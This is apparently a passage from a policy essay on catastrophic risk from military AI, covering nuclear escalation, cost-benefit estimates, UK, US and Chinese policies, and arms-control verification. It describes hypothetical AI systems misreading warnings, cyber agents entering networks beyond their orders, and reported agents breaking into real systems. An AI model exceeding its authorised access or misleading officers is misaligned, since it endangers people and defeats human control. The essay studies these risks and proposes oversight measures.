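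But a war can also result from decisions that are lawful or that the targeting rules do not cover. Simmons-Edler and colleagues imagine an AI system patrolling a tense border that mistakes warning shots for an attack and recommends returning fire. An officer who honestly believed the warning and fired only at soldiers might have broken no targeting rule, yet two nuclear powers could be fighting. The law on when states may use force also applies, but it does little to correct an honest mistake made in seconds.

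An AI system's performance can also change after lawyers have approved it, because developers retrain the model or the enemy changes its vehicles and tactics, and operators may not notice. Existing rules give little guidance on how large an update must be to require new testing. A more defensible premise is that good targeting rules prevent some dangerous errors but don't address several of the main ways a catastrophe could happen. That still justifies further policy, provided the policy works.

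### Whether caution helps rivals

A government that slows down may let its adversaries get ahead. In *Existential Risks and Global Governance Issues Around AI and Robotics*, a study for the free-market R Street Institute, Thierer (2023) argues that many nations would never give up AI capabilities that their adversaries were developing. On this view, the United States should talk to other countries about dangerous uses while making sure it matches its rivals' capabilities.

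The objection is most serious when caution could itself make a catastrophe more likely. Suppose one country spends two years testing an AI air-defence system while its neighbour quickly builds drones that can overwhelm its existing defences. The neighbour may decide that it can now win a war. The first country's caution would then have made war more likely, and could have made nuclear war more likely too if either country had nuclear weapons.

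The strength of this objection depends on which precautions a government takes. Thierer mainly opposes bans, pauses and a global regulator, and favours constant communication between countries. Many precautions are far less restrictive than a ban. For example, a warning centre that uses AI only as an extra check gives a rival almost no advantage. Testing can even be an advantage, because a system that fails in combat helps the enemy. Whittlestone and colleagues want the ministry to ask whether AI is reliable enough to offer a real advantage before deploying it. CNAS adds that avoiding accidents would spare the United States a public backlash that could hold back its AI development.

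Racing also carries risks. *Against racing to AGI* argues that a race leaves governments less time to calm crises and negotiate over nuclear weapons. A state that gained a better weapon by racing could still end up less safe.

Other precautions make a military less effective. A warship facing fifty incoming drones cannot wait for an officer to approve each shot, and a navy that insisted on this might lose the ship. In such cases the objection is correct, and a government has to decide whether the added safety justifies the military disadvantage. It may well decide differently for a ship's guns than for a nuclear command centre.

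There is some evidence that policy could reduce the risk, though it also comes from surveys. The specialists whom Saeri and colleagues surveyed expected "pragmatic" measures to cut the chance of a catastrophe from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks from 21 to 12 per cent. But Saeri and colleagues did not specify the measures or ask what they would cost. Williams and colleagues asked about six specific nuclear policies, which the median expert thought would together halve the risk of a nuclear catastrophe. One was a "failsafe review", in which every nuclear-armed state looks for ways its weapons could be used by accident or mistake. The median expert gave this only a 15 per cent chance of adoption. One government could review its own systems without waiting for the others, but this would probably achieve less.

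### What a small reduction in risk is worth

Suppose a nuclear-armed state is considering an independent review of the AI in its warning and command systems, at a cost of $200 million a year. The war it wants to prevent would kill 10 million people. The state values preventing one death at $10 million, somewhat less than US regulators do, so it values preventing the deaths in such a war at $100 trillion. The review is worth its cost if it lowers the annual probability of war by at least two in a million ($200 million divided by $100 trillion). A reduction of two in a million would save an average of 20 lives a year.

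Whether it does so depends on the annual chance of such a war, the share of that chance that comes from AI in these systems, and the share of the AI risk that the review would remove. The nuclear experts' median of 5 per cent by 2045 is about 0.24 per cent a year if spread evenly, and the superforecasters' 1 per cent is about 0.05 per cent. The table's figures for the two shares are guesses.

| View | Chance of war per year | Share due to AI | Share the review removes | Reduction per year | Value per year |
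|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 0.24% | 10% | 20% | 48 in a million | $4.8 billion |
| Moderate | 0.05% | 5% | 10% | 2.5 in a million | $250 million |
| Sceptical | 0.05% | 1% | 5% | 0.25 in a million | $25 million |

The review is worth 24 times its cost on the worried view, barely more than its cost on the moderate view, and an eighth of its cost on the sceptical view. The available evidence does not rule out any of the three views.

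The number of deaths matters as much as the probabilities. If the government counted only its own citizens, and they made up a tenth of the dead, the review would have to reduce the risk by 20 in a million, and it would be justified only on the worried view. If the war killed 5 billion people, Shulman and Thornley's threshold for a global catastrophe, a reduction of four in a billion would be enough. But such a war is less likely than one that kills 10 million, so the chance of war in the table would have to be lower.

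The nuclear survey allows a rough check without guessing about AI. The median superforecaster thought that $500 million in funding would raise the chance of failsafe reviews being adopted from 7 to 10 per cent, and that the reviews would cut the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by 10 per cent. Multiplying these changes by the 1 per cent chance of a catastrophe and 10 million deaths gives 300 lives saved, at about $1.7 million each. The median expert's answers give 15,000 lives, at about $33,000 each. The two costs per life differ by a factor of fifty, but both are well below $10 million.

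These calculations all count only the people a war would kill, not the generations who might never be born. Shulman and Thornley think governments should reason this way. Many voters do not accept that failing to create future generations would be an overwhelming moral loss, and a policy based on that idea could require extreme sacrifices from living people for tiny reductions in risk.

The example also assumes that the review can only help. If the review delayed software that would have caught a false alarm, and so raised the annual chance of war by 2.5 in a million, it would cancel the whole benefit on the moderate view. No ministry could measure such a small change, so it would have to judge whether each precaution has a plausible way of working, as a second, independent sensor does. When the possible losses are this large, almost any cheap measure passes the test once someone assumes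 that it helps a little, so that assumption needs more scrutiny than the arithmetic.

### Whether talk of extinction makes military AI less safe

Some critics object to how people discuss extreme risk, regardless of how likely it is. Khlaaf and West think this way of discussing it has helped speed up the adoption of military AI and weaken its safety standards.

Khlaaf and West draw on Chauncey Starr, an engineer on the Manhattan Project who later helped found the study of technological risk. Starr thought technical experts in a democracy should estimate a risk, while the public and its representatives should decide how much of it to accept. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now make both judgments, although they profit from the systems they are judging.

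They think companies have distorted the term "safety case," among others. In traditional engineering, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. The acceptable level of risk comes first, and the safety case has to show that the system meets it. Google DeepMind's safety framework instead uses a safety case to help set that level. An official who sees the familiar term might assume that a model has passed a much stricter test than it has.

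This is good evidence that the language has become looser, but weaker evidence that fear of extinction is the cause. Defence ministries have other reasons to buy AI quickly, including the war in Ukraine and pressure from vendors. Warnings about extinction can also lead people to support very different policies. Some conclude that their country must build advanced AI first, and others that nobody should build it yet. The critique applies much more to the first group than to the second.

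Khlaaf and West are also concerned about the people military AI is already helping to kill. They describe Israel's use of AI in Gaza, where language models transcribed and translated intercepted calls to help identify targets, despite evidence that such models handle Arabic poorly. Another program estimated the number of civilians in an area by counting mobile phones, without allowing for phones that were switched off or children who had none. Compared with errors like these, a debate about superintelligence can look like a way to avoid responsibility. Thierer, who wants much less regulation than they do, shares part of this worry and warns that "threat inflation" can divert attention and resources.

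None of these sources measures how attention is divided. CNAS thinks catastrophic risks are the neglected ones. In the diplomatic talks on military AI, lawful targeting already gets nearly all the attention, so a few hours on nuclear escalation would hardly displace it. The distraction objection is more convincing inside a defence ministry with a small safety staff, where a specialist who spends a month on an unlikely scenario has a month less to check targeting systems already in use.

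Fear can also help create rules. Kritski and Almeida (2026) argue in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* that governments accepted nuclear arms control and the 1972 ban on biological weapons partly because people recognised how terrible the alternatives were. Kritski and Almeida chose examples that support their case, and fear of falling behind also helped produce the arms races. Still, these examples are a reason to doubt that talking about the worst outcomes always weakens safeguards.

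### Measures that serve both concerns

People worried about present civilian deaths and people worried about a future catastrophe could support many of the same rules. The most useful rule would have public authorities, not vendors, decide how often a system may fail in a given use. Testers would then check the system in unfamiliar conditions and again after every significant update. These tests might reveal that a translation model mistranslates a local dialect, or that a warning model classifies a research rocket as an attack.

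Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose common standards for such tests. Each government would use its own staff to run them, so it would not have to reveal how its weapons work. They would also ban AI systems from giving orders to soldiers, because people tend to trust software that sounds confident. The ban could protect civilians from a bad order and give officers more time to question an attack that might escalate a war.

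Whittlestone and colleagues recommend an advisory panel on extreme risks from AI in defence. The panel would be cheap, but if technologists ended up deciding how much risk the public should bear, it could repeat the problem that Khlaaf and West describe. To avoid this, a government could have the panel estimate the risks and leave ministers and the legislature to set the limits.

The two concerns do not always lead to the same policy. A ban on AI in nuclear launch decisions would not protect civilians in a conventional war. Better target recognition might save many of them, but it could also help a government hunt down members of one ethnic group.

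## What national military policies say and do about extreme risk

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) commits the ministry, at least on paper, to considering "extreme and even existential risks" from AI. The United States has a law on global catastrophes and several on military AI, but the first is barely connected to the others. China has warned other governments about AI and strategic stability but has published very little about what its own forces must do.

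### Britain's promise of 2022

The British commitment is part of one sentence on future security policy, which also requires the ministry to adapt its risk management to the uncertainty. Nearby passages warn of new weapons of mass destruction, escalation at machine speed, and disinformation severe enough to paralyse national decision-making. The ministry planned to study such dangers through wargames, and wanted to learn from finance, where fast and fiercely competitive markets have protocols to limit shocks.

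The strategy calls it "critical" to engage with potential adversaries because AI-enabled forces may look like ordinary ones but behave unexpectedly. In a crisis, a government might need to know whether a rival's drone had acted on orders or because of its software. The ministry promised to develop codes of conduct and other confidence-building measures with its allies, and to maintain "human political control" of British nuclear weapons regardless of any use of AI in strategic systems. That wording allows the ministry to use AI in those systems, including for the warnings a prime minister would see.

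The arrangements for carrying all this out were much weaker. "There is no single overall owner for AI in Defence", according to the strategy's overview. One office set policy, another handled technical questions, and each command had six months to respond with its own plans. The four immediate priorities were better data, a new Defence AI Centre, a responsible approach to AI, and technology roadmaps. No official had a deadline for producing anything about extreme risks.

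A week after publication, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a London think tank, pointed to this gap. Whittlestone and colleagues, who had commented on earlier drafts, welcomed the commitment and made four requests:

1. Explain how existing safety rules would change for AI, and when the ministry would decide that the risks of using it outweighed the benefits.
2. Recruit and train specialists in AI safety and ethics as well as people who can build systems.
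3. Consider the "three lines" model of risk management, in which the people who run a system manage its risks, a second group oversees them, and a third gives independent assurance.
4. Set up an advisory panel on extreme risks from AI in defence.

They wanted a separate panel because people who are good at finding everyday faults may not be good at foreseeing rare disasters. They also asked the ministry to set some red lines in advance. A simple statistical model that is fixed after training needs different rules from a system that keeps learning in the field, and a project team under pressure to deliver is badly placed to work out those rules itself.

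### What the ministry set up

The UK Ministry of Defence did not create the extreme-risk panel, as far as its published documents show. It already had an AI Ethics Advisory Panel, founded in 2021, with members from academia, industry and civil society. The ministry's page *Ministry of Defence AI Ethics Advisory Panel* describes it as an advisory body with no power to make decisions and no formal place in the ministry's governance.

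Detailed rules followed in November 2024 in JSP 936. According to AGORA's *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*, a summary in a database of AI laws and policies, JSP 936 requires military AI to comply with the law and with five principles, including human responsibility and reliability, and gives guidance on safety, security and assurance. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) is a report by the Responsible AI Senior Officers, who are meant to apply these rules in their own parts of the department. The UK Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel minutes 27 September 2024* (2024) describe these officers as still "in the foothills" and unsure how to find the resources.

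These institutions could prevent some dangerous errors, but they mostly check whether a particular system is reliable and who is accountable for it, much as a weapons review does. Someone could apply all five principles to a submarine-tracking program without considering how a nuclear-armed rival would react to it.

In December 2023 a House of Lords committee urged the UK government to lead international efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications. The Ministry of Defence's *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024) repeated the promise of human political control and neither accepted nor rejected a prohibition. It mentioned research on how miscommunication might cause inadvertent escalation. Ministers also said they would consider applying the Bletchley Declaration more explicitly when they refreshed defence policy. That declaration, which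 28 countries including China and the United States agreed at a British summit in 2023, warns of "catastrophic" harm from the most capable models. A month after this reply, the government commissioned the RAND Europe study that graded AI risks by severity. The 2022 commitment therefore led to some analysis, but no permanent body had to act on it.

The ethics panel might have taken on the task, since its terms of reference are broad. By December 2025 it had met eleven times in about four years, and ten months had passed since the previous meeting. The UK Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2025) record that members asked to meet more often and that the ministry had yet to confirm the panel's future chair. Members wanted the next policy to recognise progress towards artificial general intelligence and what it could mean for human control. They also suggested giving operators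 ways to disagree with a machine and tracking every AI system that had contributed to a decision. Both ideas would help in a nuclear crisis, but the minutes record no discussion of nuclear crises or any other catastrophe.

### Whether the promise survived 2026

The strategy was due for a refresh in mid-2024. Two years later, the ministry's leaders were still promising a new "Defence Strategic Approach to AI" in an open letter to staff, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026). Its signatories include Defence Secretary John Healey, the head of the armed forces and the official in charge of the nuclear programme. The letter's main message is that Britain must adopt AI faster than its adversaries. A new Rapid AI Delivery Taskforce, or RAID, is to work on intelligence analysis, electronic warfare, planning and drone swarms. The letter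 does not mention extreme risks or talks with potential adversaries.

A letter about adopting AI does not repeal earlier policy, and some of its promises could revive the 2022 commitment. The ministry is to assess how AI changes the risks and opportunities of deterrence. It will also work with the AI Security Institute, a civilian government body that tests frontier models, to explore how to evaluate any supplier's model quickly. But staff are also asked to "move away from scepticism" about AI. That is reasonable advice for someone drafting a budget, but it could be terrible for an officer watching a warning screen, since scepticism ended the false alarms of 1979 and 1983.

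Critics see a broader retreat from caution. Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, reports in *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* that RAID has £100 million and exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. It also reports that the ministry has replaced the ethics panel with an "AI Expert Advisory Group", although the ministry's page on the panel mentions no replacement. The UK Defence Journal describes research by the defence think tank RUSI on the Digital Targeting Web, a planned network linking British sensors to weapons. One of the project's principles is that assurance, law, ethics and security must "accelerate tempo". Good testing can do that by giving commanders confidence in a system, but officials who take the principle literally could not justify any test that delays a system.

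The politicians responsible have also changed. Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026) records that Healey resigned over the summer, that Dan Jarvis succeeded him but was soon replaced by Wes Streeting, and that Andy Burnham became prime minister. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) describes two agreements the new government then made, one that lets Britain train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data and a partnership with the United States on AI and autonomy. The paper calls for mandatory testing and more openness about how the ministry uses AI. No minister appears to have withdrawn the 2022 promise, but it is hard to identify anyone responsible for keeping it.

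### American laws on catastrophe and on weapons

The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act requires the United States government to assess risks that could significantly harm or set back human civilisation at the global scale. Congress passed it in December 2022 as part of that year's defence act, but gave the lead to the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency. Every ten years, the two agencies must assess the risks for the following thirty years. The law requires them to consider threats including nuclear war, pandemics and emerging technologies, whether the harm is deliberate or accidental.

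Henry Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues at RAND carried out the first assessment, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (2024), which examined AI alongside nuclear war, pandemics, climate change, asteroids and supervolcanoes. Much of their concern about AI is that it could make other catastrophes more likely. The Act's further requirements are mostly about civil defence, such as planning how to meet people's basic needs after a catastrophe, and do not oblige the Pentagon to change a weapon or a command system. Because assessments are ten years apart, the government could also wait until the 2030s before assessing AI again.

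The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, was first issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before fielding. Developers must show that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an adversary that adapts, and must minimise the chance and consequences of unintended attacks. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

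Some of these rules would reduce the risk of an accidental war. But the directive exempts cyber capabilities and does not cover software that only advises a commander. It therefore leaves out two of the more plausible routes to catastrophe: an AI agent that enters a rival's nuclear network by mistake and a program that misreads a warning. The 2023 directive was still in force in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in describing the terms of its agreement with the Pentagon.

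Congress dealt with nuclear weapons separately. The defence act for fiscal 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The policy has no penalty attached, and it mainly protects the steps after the president has decided. A stronger bill, which was introduced in 2023 but did not pass, would have barred federal money for any autonomous system that launches a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control.

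The defence act for fiscal 2026 comes closer to what CLTR wanted in Britain. It requires the Pentagon to set up an AI Futures Steering Committee by April 2026, led by the deputy defence secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee is to study AI more advanced than today's, including artificial general intelligence, and propose how to adopt it, govern it and reduce its risks. Its leaders can give orders, which no British advisory panel could, but they also run the organisation that wants the technology, and the law does not require a majority of outside experts. The committee must report to Congress by the end of January 2027, and its mandate expires that December.

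Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had meanwhile set a different direction in a strategy memorandum of January 2026, telling the department to make new AI models available within thirty days of their public release. He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite do what people intend. This may be right for software that schedules repairs, but the memorandum applies the same judgment across the department, where the harm a misaligned system could do varies enormously.

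### A supplier's attempt to set limits

The same memorandum told officials to write "any lawful use" into contracts for AI, which brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, whose Claude models were already part of the Maven targeting system. Anthropic was willing to support most military work, but not mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. It objected to the weapons mainly on technical grounds. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person, but he did not rule out such weapons permanently.

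Pentagon officials replied that they had no plans for either use, but that a company should not decide which lawful operations the armed forces could carry out. According to The Washington Post, the two sides also argued about a hypothetical nuclear missile launched at the United States. An official claimed that Amodei had suggested the Pentagon could call the company to work something out. Anthropic denied this and said it had agreed to let the military use Claude for missile defence. Whichever account is right, the example explains the government's worry that a dispute over contract terms could surface during an attack.

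At the end of February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might use for sabotage. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. Anthropic sued. In August a federal court in California found one designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, but in September an appeals court upheld another, made under a different law, by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reported in November that the majority had accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Next Web reported that Anthropic had asked the full court in October to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

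There is a good case for letting suppliers set some limits, because the developer of an AI model may know better than its customer when the model fails. Aircraft manufacturers similarly tell air forces how much weight a wing can bear, and this isn't seen as interfering in strategy. But Anthropic's limit on surveillance concerned civil liberties rather than reliability, and the government had a stronger case that elected officials should decide that question. Neither exception covered using Claude to analyse a nuclear warning or plan a strike on a rival's radars.

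The dispute also shows that one company's terms can give little protection when a competitor is ready to take the contract. Allies face a further problem. The British ministry wants the US government's help getting access to American frontier models, while Cole and Wilkinson report that some in Westminster fear a foreign "kill switch". If a country relies on a supplier's limits for its safety, another government may have the power to remove them.

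### China's papers

China's best-known statement on the subject is a position paper on military AI that it submitted to the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in December 2021. The paper asks states, "especially major countries", to develop military AI prudently and not to seek absolute military advantage. It warns of strategic miscalculation, loss of mutual trust, escalation, and damage to the global strategic balance. It also calls for humans to keep control of weapons and be able to suspend them at any time. Of the official texts discussed here, it focuses most on the risk of war between great powers, but it does not mention extinction or set a threshold for catastrophe.

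The government returned to these themes in its November 2025 white paper on arms control, which discusses AI together with outer space and cyberspace. The Foreign Ministry's Department of Arms Control, which also deals with nuclear and biological weapons, handles much of China's diplomacy on AI. Its diplomats are therefore likely to know about hotlines, inspections and first strikes. They may also treat proposals about AI safety as bids for military advantage, which arms-control negotiators are trained to look for.

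China's proposals on autonomous weapons are much narrower than its general language suggests. In a 2018 paper, it listed five characteristics of the weapons it meant: they would be lethal, act without any human involvement, be impossible to terminate, kill indiscriminately, and evolve by learning in ways that exceed human expectations. A 2022 paper used a similar list to describe "unacceptable" weapons. This list fairly describes a weapon that has escaped control, but no competent general would order such a weapon, so a ban would leave almost every real programme untouched.

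The larger difficulty is that diplomats wrote these papers and addressed them to other countries. The People's Liberation Army answers to the Communist Party's Central Military Commission, which has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09. China may have strict internal rules that it hasn't published. Outsiders learned only years later about the procedures Soviet and American officers had for checking a warning. But a foreign government can't tell from the published record whether a Chinese commander has to test an AI system before using it, or who could order that commander to switch it off.

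### What a serious policy would contain

A serious policy would begin by making one senior official answerable to the defence minister for extreme risks from AI across conventional, cyber and nuclear forces, with access to secret programmes in all three. The official would need to cover all three because the most dangerous cases involve more than one, as when a cyber unit attacks an air-defence network that also carries nuclear orders. The official should not also be responsible for how quickly the armed forces adopt AI.

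The owner would first write a list of scenarios, each setting out the chain of events, the systems involved, and the point at which someone could still stop it. Each scenario would need to be specific enough for an engineer to know what to change, such as "a model that combines radar and satellite data reports an attack, and the duty officer cannot see that the radar has detected nothing" rather than "AI causes nuclear war." Outside experts with security clearance could add cases the ministry would rather not think about, including those in which its own forces cause the disaster.

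The policy would also need thresholds for stopping, set before anyone is under pressure to continue. American stock exchanges have the kind of protocol the British strategy hoped to learn from. They halt trading for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent in a day, and again at 13 per cent, so nobody has to decide during a panic whether to stop. A military version might suspend every copy of a cyber agent as soon as one entered a network outside its orders, and require someone other than the programme's manager to approve a restart. In wartime a commander may have good reasons to override such a rule, so the policy should specify who can do so and require them to record why.

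Independent testing means that the testers don't answer to the people buying the system. The Pentagon has had such an office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, since the 1980s, but in May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered its staff cut by about half. In Britain, the AI Security Institute could do the testing if the Ministry of Defence gave it access to classified systems and agreed in advance that a failed test would delay deployment. Testers would have to test the software together with the people who use it, because a model that performs well on its own may still mislead a tired officer.

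Finally, the policy would require people to report near misses. Suppose twenty headquarters use the same model, and each sees a particular dangerous error once in ten years. Each might dismiss it as a freak event, but someone who collected all the reports would see two a year and could look for the cause. American aviation has had a similar system since 1976. Pilots report mistakes to NASA instead of the regulator, and those who promptly report an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. The British ministry may lack even the basic records for such a system. Thomas (2026), in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents*, reports that the ministry leaves individual staff to check what AI has produced for these documents. Tracking AI in office work is easier than tracking its secret uses, so the ministry may struggle with those too.

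An American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 shows what such reports might reveal. It killed at least 157 people, most of them children. Drone Wars UK summarises a Bloomberg investigation of the strike. The school had once been part of a military site but had been walled off for at least nine years. Staff had to reassess more than a thousand potential targets in days, and some expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, although people familiar with the contracts said the government was primarily responsible for the quality of the data. If officers made the same assumption about a nuclear warning system, each safeguard could fail because people were relying on another one. Palantir has since added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target. The Pentagon announced an investigation in March but had not published a report more than six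 months later, so other users of Maven, including NATO, have had to learn about the failure largely from journalists.

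## Why rival states find these scenarios hard to discuss

Rival states have reasons not to discuss how military AI could cause a catastrophe, even one that would hurt them both. They cannot easily check each other's promises, they may give away secrets by describing what they fear, and each suspects the other of raising safety to gain an advantage. If the Pentagon is slow to tell its allies what went wrong at Minab, it is much less likely to tell China how its AI might fail in a nuclear crisis. The officials who do meet may have little to do with weapons and know less about the technology than the companies that build it.

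### Inspections that reveal too much

Two rivals that would end an arms race evenly matched could save money by agreeing to limits, but they seldom do. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that this is because inspections reveal too much. The usual explanation is that each state fears the other will cheat in secret, but a state can remove that fear by letting inspectors in. A deal needs enough inspection to make cheating likely to be detected. However, inspectors may also learn how well a base is guarded or what an army lacks, and if they learn enough, their government may do better by attacking or building up its own forces than by keeping the deal.

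A simplified version of their model shows how these two requirements can conflict. Suppose that keeping an agreement is worth 10 to a state, building a secret weapon undetected is worth 30, and getting caught is worth nothing. The state will comply only if the chance of detection is at least two-thirds. If its rival's satellites and spies can achieve that on their own, the two can make a deal without inspections. If they can achieve only 40 per cent, inspectors have to make up the difference. But suppose that any inspections thorough enough to raise the chance of detection above 50 per cent would also show the rival how to destroy the state's air defences. Then no level of inspection works, because at 50 per cent the state would cheat and at 67 per cent its rival would have a reason to attack. A more valuable weapon makes the problem worse, since one worth 100 would require a 90 per cent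 chance of detection.

Distrust alone is not the obstacle in this model. If inspections revealed nothing except cheating, even bitter enemies could always find a workable deal.

The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930 could limit battleships without inspections because a battleship took years to build and spies could see it in the yard. Limits on air forces would have needed inspectors because a factory could switch from airliners to bombers. Britain opposed inspections. In 1932 the Admiralty admitted privately that some stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low, which was acceptable only while other countries did not know. Ministers also feared that France would stop believing Britain's promise to defend it if the French saw how weak Britain was.

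In Iraq the same problem contributed to a war. Saddam Hussein's government obstructed inspections of presidential palaces and the Special Security Office. The office had hidden weapons programmes, but it also protected Saddam from assassination. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of guilt, although Iraq had suspended the programmes by 1996. Saddam had reason to fear the inspections, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was encouraging plots to overthrow him.

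Negotiators can sometimes design inspections that reveal less. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, which were small enough to move on launchers at night. American officials later realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms. The 1987 treaty provided for narrower access. At one missile factory, inspectors could use a sensor to check whether a departing missile was banned without learning the design of the permitted ones.

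The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, so the problem is common. How often it was the main reason states failed to reach a deal is harder to establish, because states that never wanted a deal may also refuse inspections. In *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, Weisiger (2024) therefore examines why adversaries negotiate at all before considering how they could enforce an agreement.

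### A missile silo and a software update

Some technologies are much harder to inspect safely than others. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe compare 24 military technologies by how easily an outsider can tell the military version from the civilian one, and by how widely the armed forces and the economy use the technology. Wide use matters because an inspector who examines a widely used technology will also learn about much else.

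| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles: the best prospects for limits | Warships and aircraft: limits are possible with little or no inspection |
| **Hard to tell apart** | Nuclear fuel plants: limits are possible with intrusive inspection | Cyber and anti-satellite weapons: almost no agreements |

Nuclear fuel plants show that a technology can be open to inspection even when its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but there are few such plants, and inspecting them reveals little about a country's other forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections would reassure Moscow that West Germany was not secretly building a bomb.

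A spacecraft that can remove debris can also disable a satellite, which makes a ban on anti-satellite weapons hard to verify. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a comprehensive ban, and that inspections might reveal too much about American space systems. Vaynman and Volpe say that technologies with both problems fall into a "dead zone", and they expect military AI to be one of them.

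Limits on military AI are harder to verify than limits on missile silos. Silos take a long time to build and stay in place, so satellites can count them. A software update could, within minutes, allow a drone to fire without waiting for permission, and the drone would look the same. To check the drone, an inspector would have to examine its software, and that knowledge would also help a rival deceive it. The inspector might even copy the software, a risk that does not arise when counting warheads. After the inspection, the owner could reinstall the forbidden version.

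Vaynman and Volpe predict that attempts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". This is probably too strong for AI as a whole, since satellites can detect large data centres, and a limit on those would be easier to check than a limit on a drone's software. They suggest that states regulate observable actions, such as attacks on a particular kind of target, instead of what a rival owns. They acknowledge that a state could then respond only after the damage was done. That may be tolerable when a drone strays across a border, but much less so when an AI agent disables a nuclear command network.

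Two governments can discuss how a false warning might spread through their command systems without agreeing to limit anything, so neither would need to inspect the other. The difficulty of verifying compliance therefore explains the lack of a treaty much better than it explains why rival states discuss these scenarios so little.

### Secrets in a scenario

Secrecy better explains the silence. Conversations about failures are most useful when they are specific, but the specifics are usually classified. Suppose an American admiral tells a Chinese counterpart that the US Navy is worried about a ship-defence model that mistakes fishing boats for attack craft in heavy rain. The Chinese navy would then know that the model exists and when it is unreliable. It could send fishing boats out in heavy rain to provoke an embarrassing mistake, or send attack craft in the hope that American crews have learned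 to ignore the model's alarms.

Officials can also give secrets away by asking questions. If an American official asks how China would respond to a hostile program in the network that carries China's nuclear orders, Chinese officials may wonder how the Americans know which network that is.

Some Americans regard such disclosures as a benefit of talking. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that former officials believe talks on AI safety offer Washington valuable insight into Beijing's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That is a sensible argument to make to sceptics in Washington, but it also gives Chinese officials a reason to say as little as possible.

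The best way to avoid this difficulty is to discuss failures that are already public, or invented ones. Historians have described the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 in detail, and OpenAI and Anthropic have published accounts of how their agents broke into real systems in 2026. Officials could ask what each government would do if a similar agent entered the other's power grid, without revealing whether either has such an agent. They could also play out a crisis between two fictional countries.

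Discussing an invented case will not reveal faults that depend on the details of a real system. But the two sides do not have to find those faults together. If the discussion persuades Chinese and American officers that a warning screen should always show the raw radar data, each side can check its own screens in private.

### Suspicions about motive

A country that leads in AI may suspect that its rival raises safety concerns to slow it down. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi urged the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September Trump had been reluctant to add new guardrails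 because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

In *Red Lines*, a CNAS report, Remler (2026) presents a more hostile version of this suspicion, arguing that China leaves terms such as "AI safety" undefined abroad, which hides what they mean at home. A 2025 Chinese safety framework, for example, lists "challenges to existing social order" among the risks. Remler is right that the two governments use "safety" differently, and American negotiators should ask what a Chinese proposal covers. But China's use of the word to justify censorship does not show that its warnings about accidental war are insincere, since such a war would threaten the Communist Party too.

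Americans also worry about theft. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports that before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies. If the accusation is correct, Chinese participants in a meeting about how American engineers test a model could also use it to learn how the model was built.

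A country that is behind in AI may suspect that safety is a pretext for keeping it behind. In October 2023, a day after the United States tightened its limits on exports of advanced chips, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative. It opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' development of AI, and "unilateral coercive measures" that disrupt supply chains.

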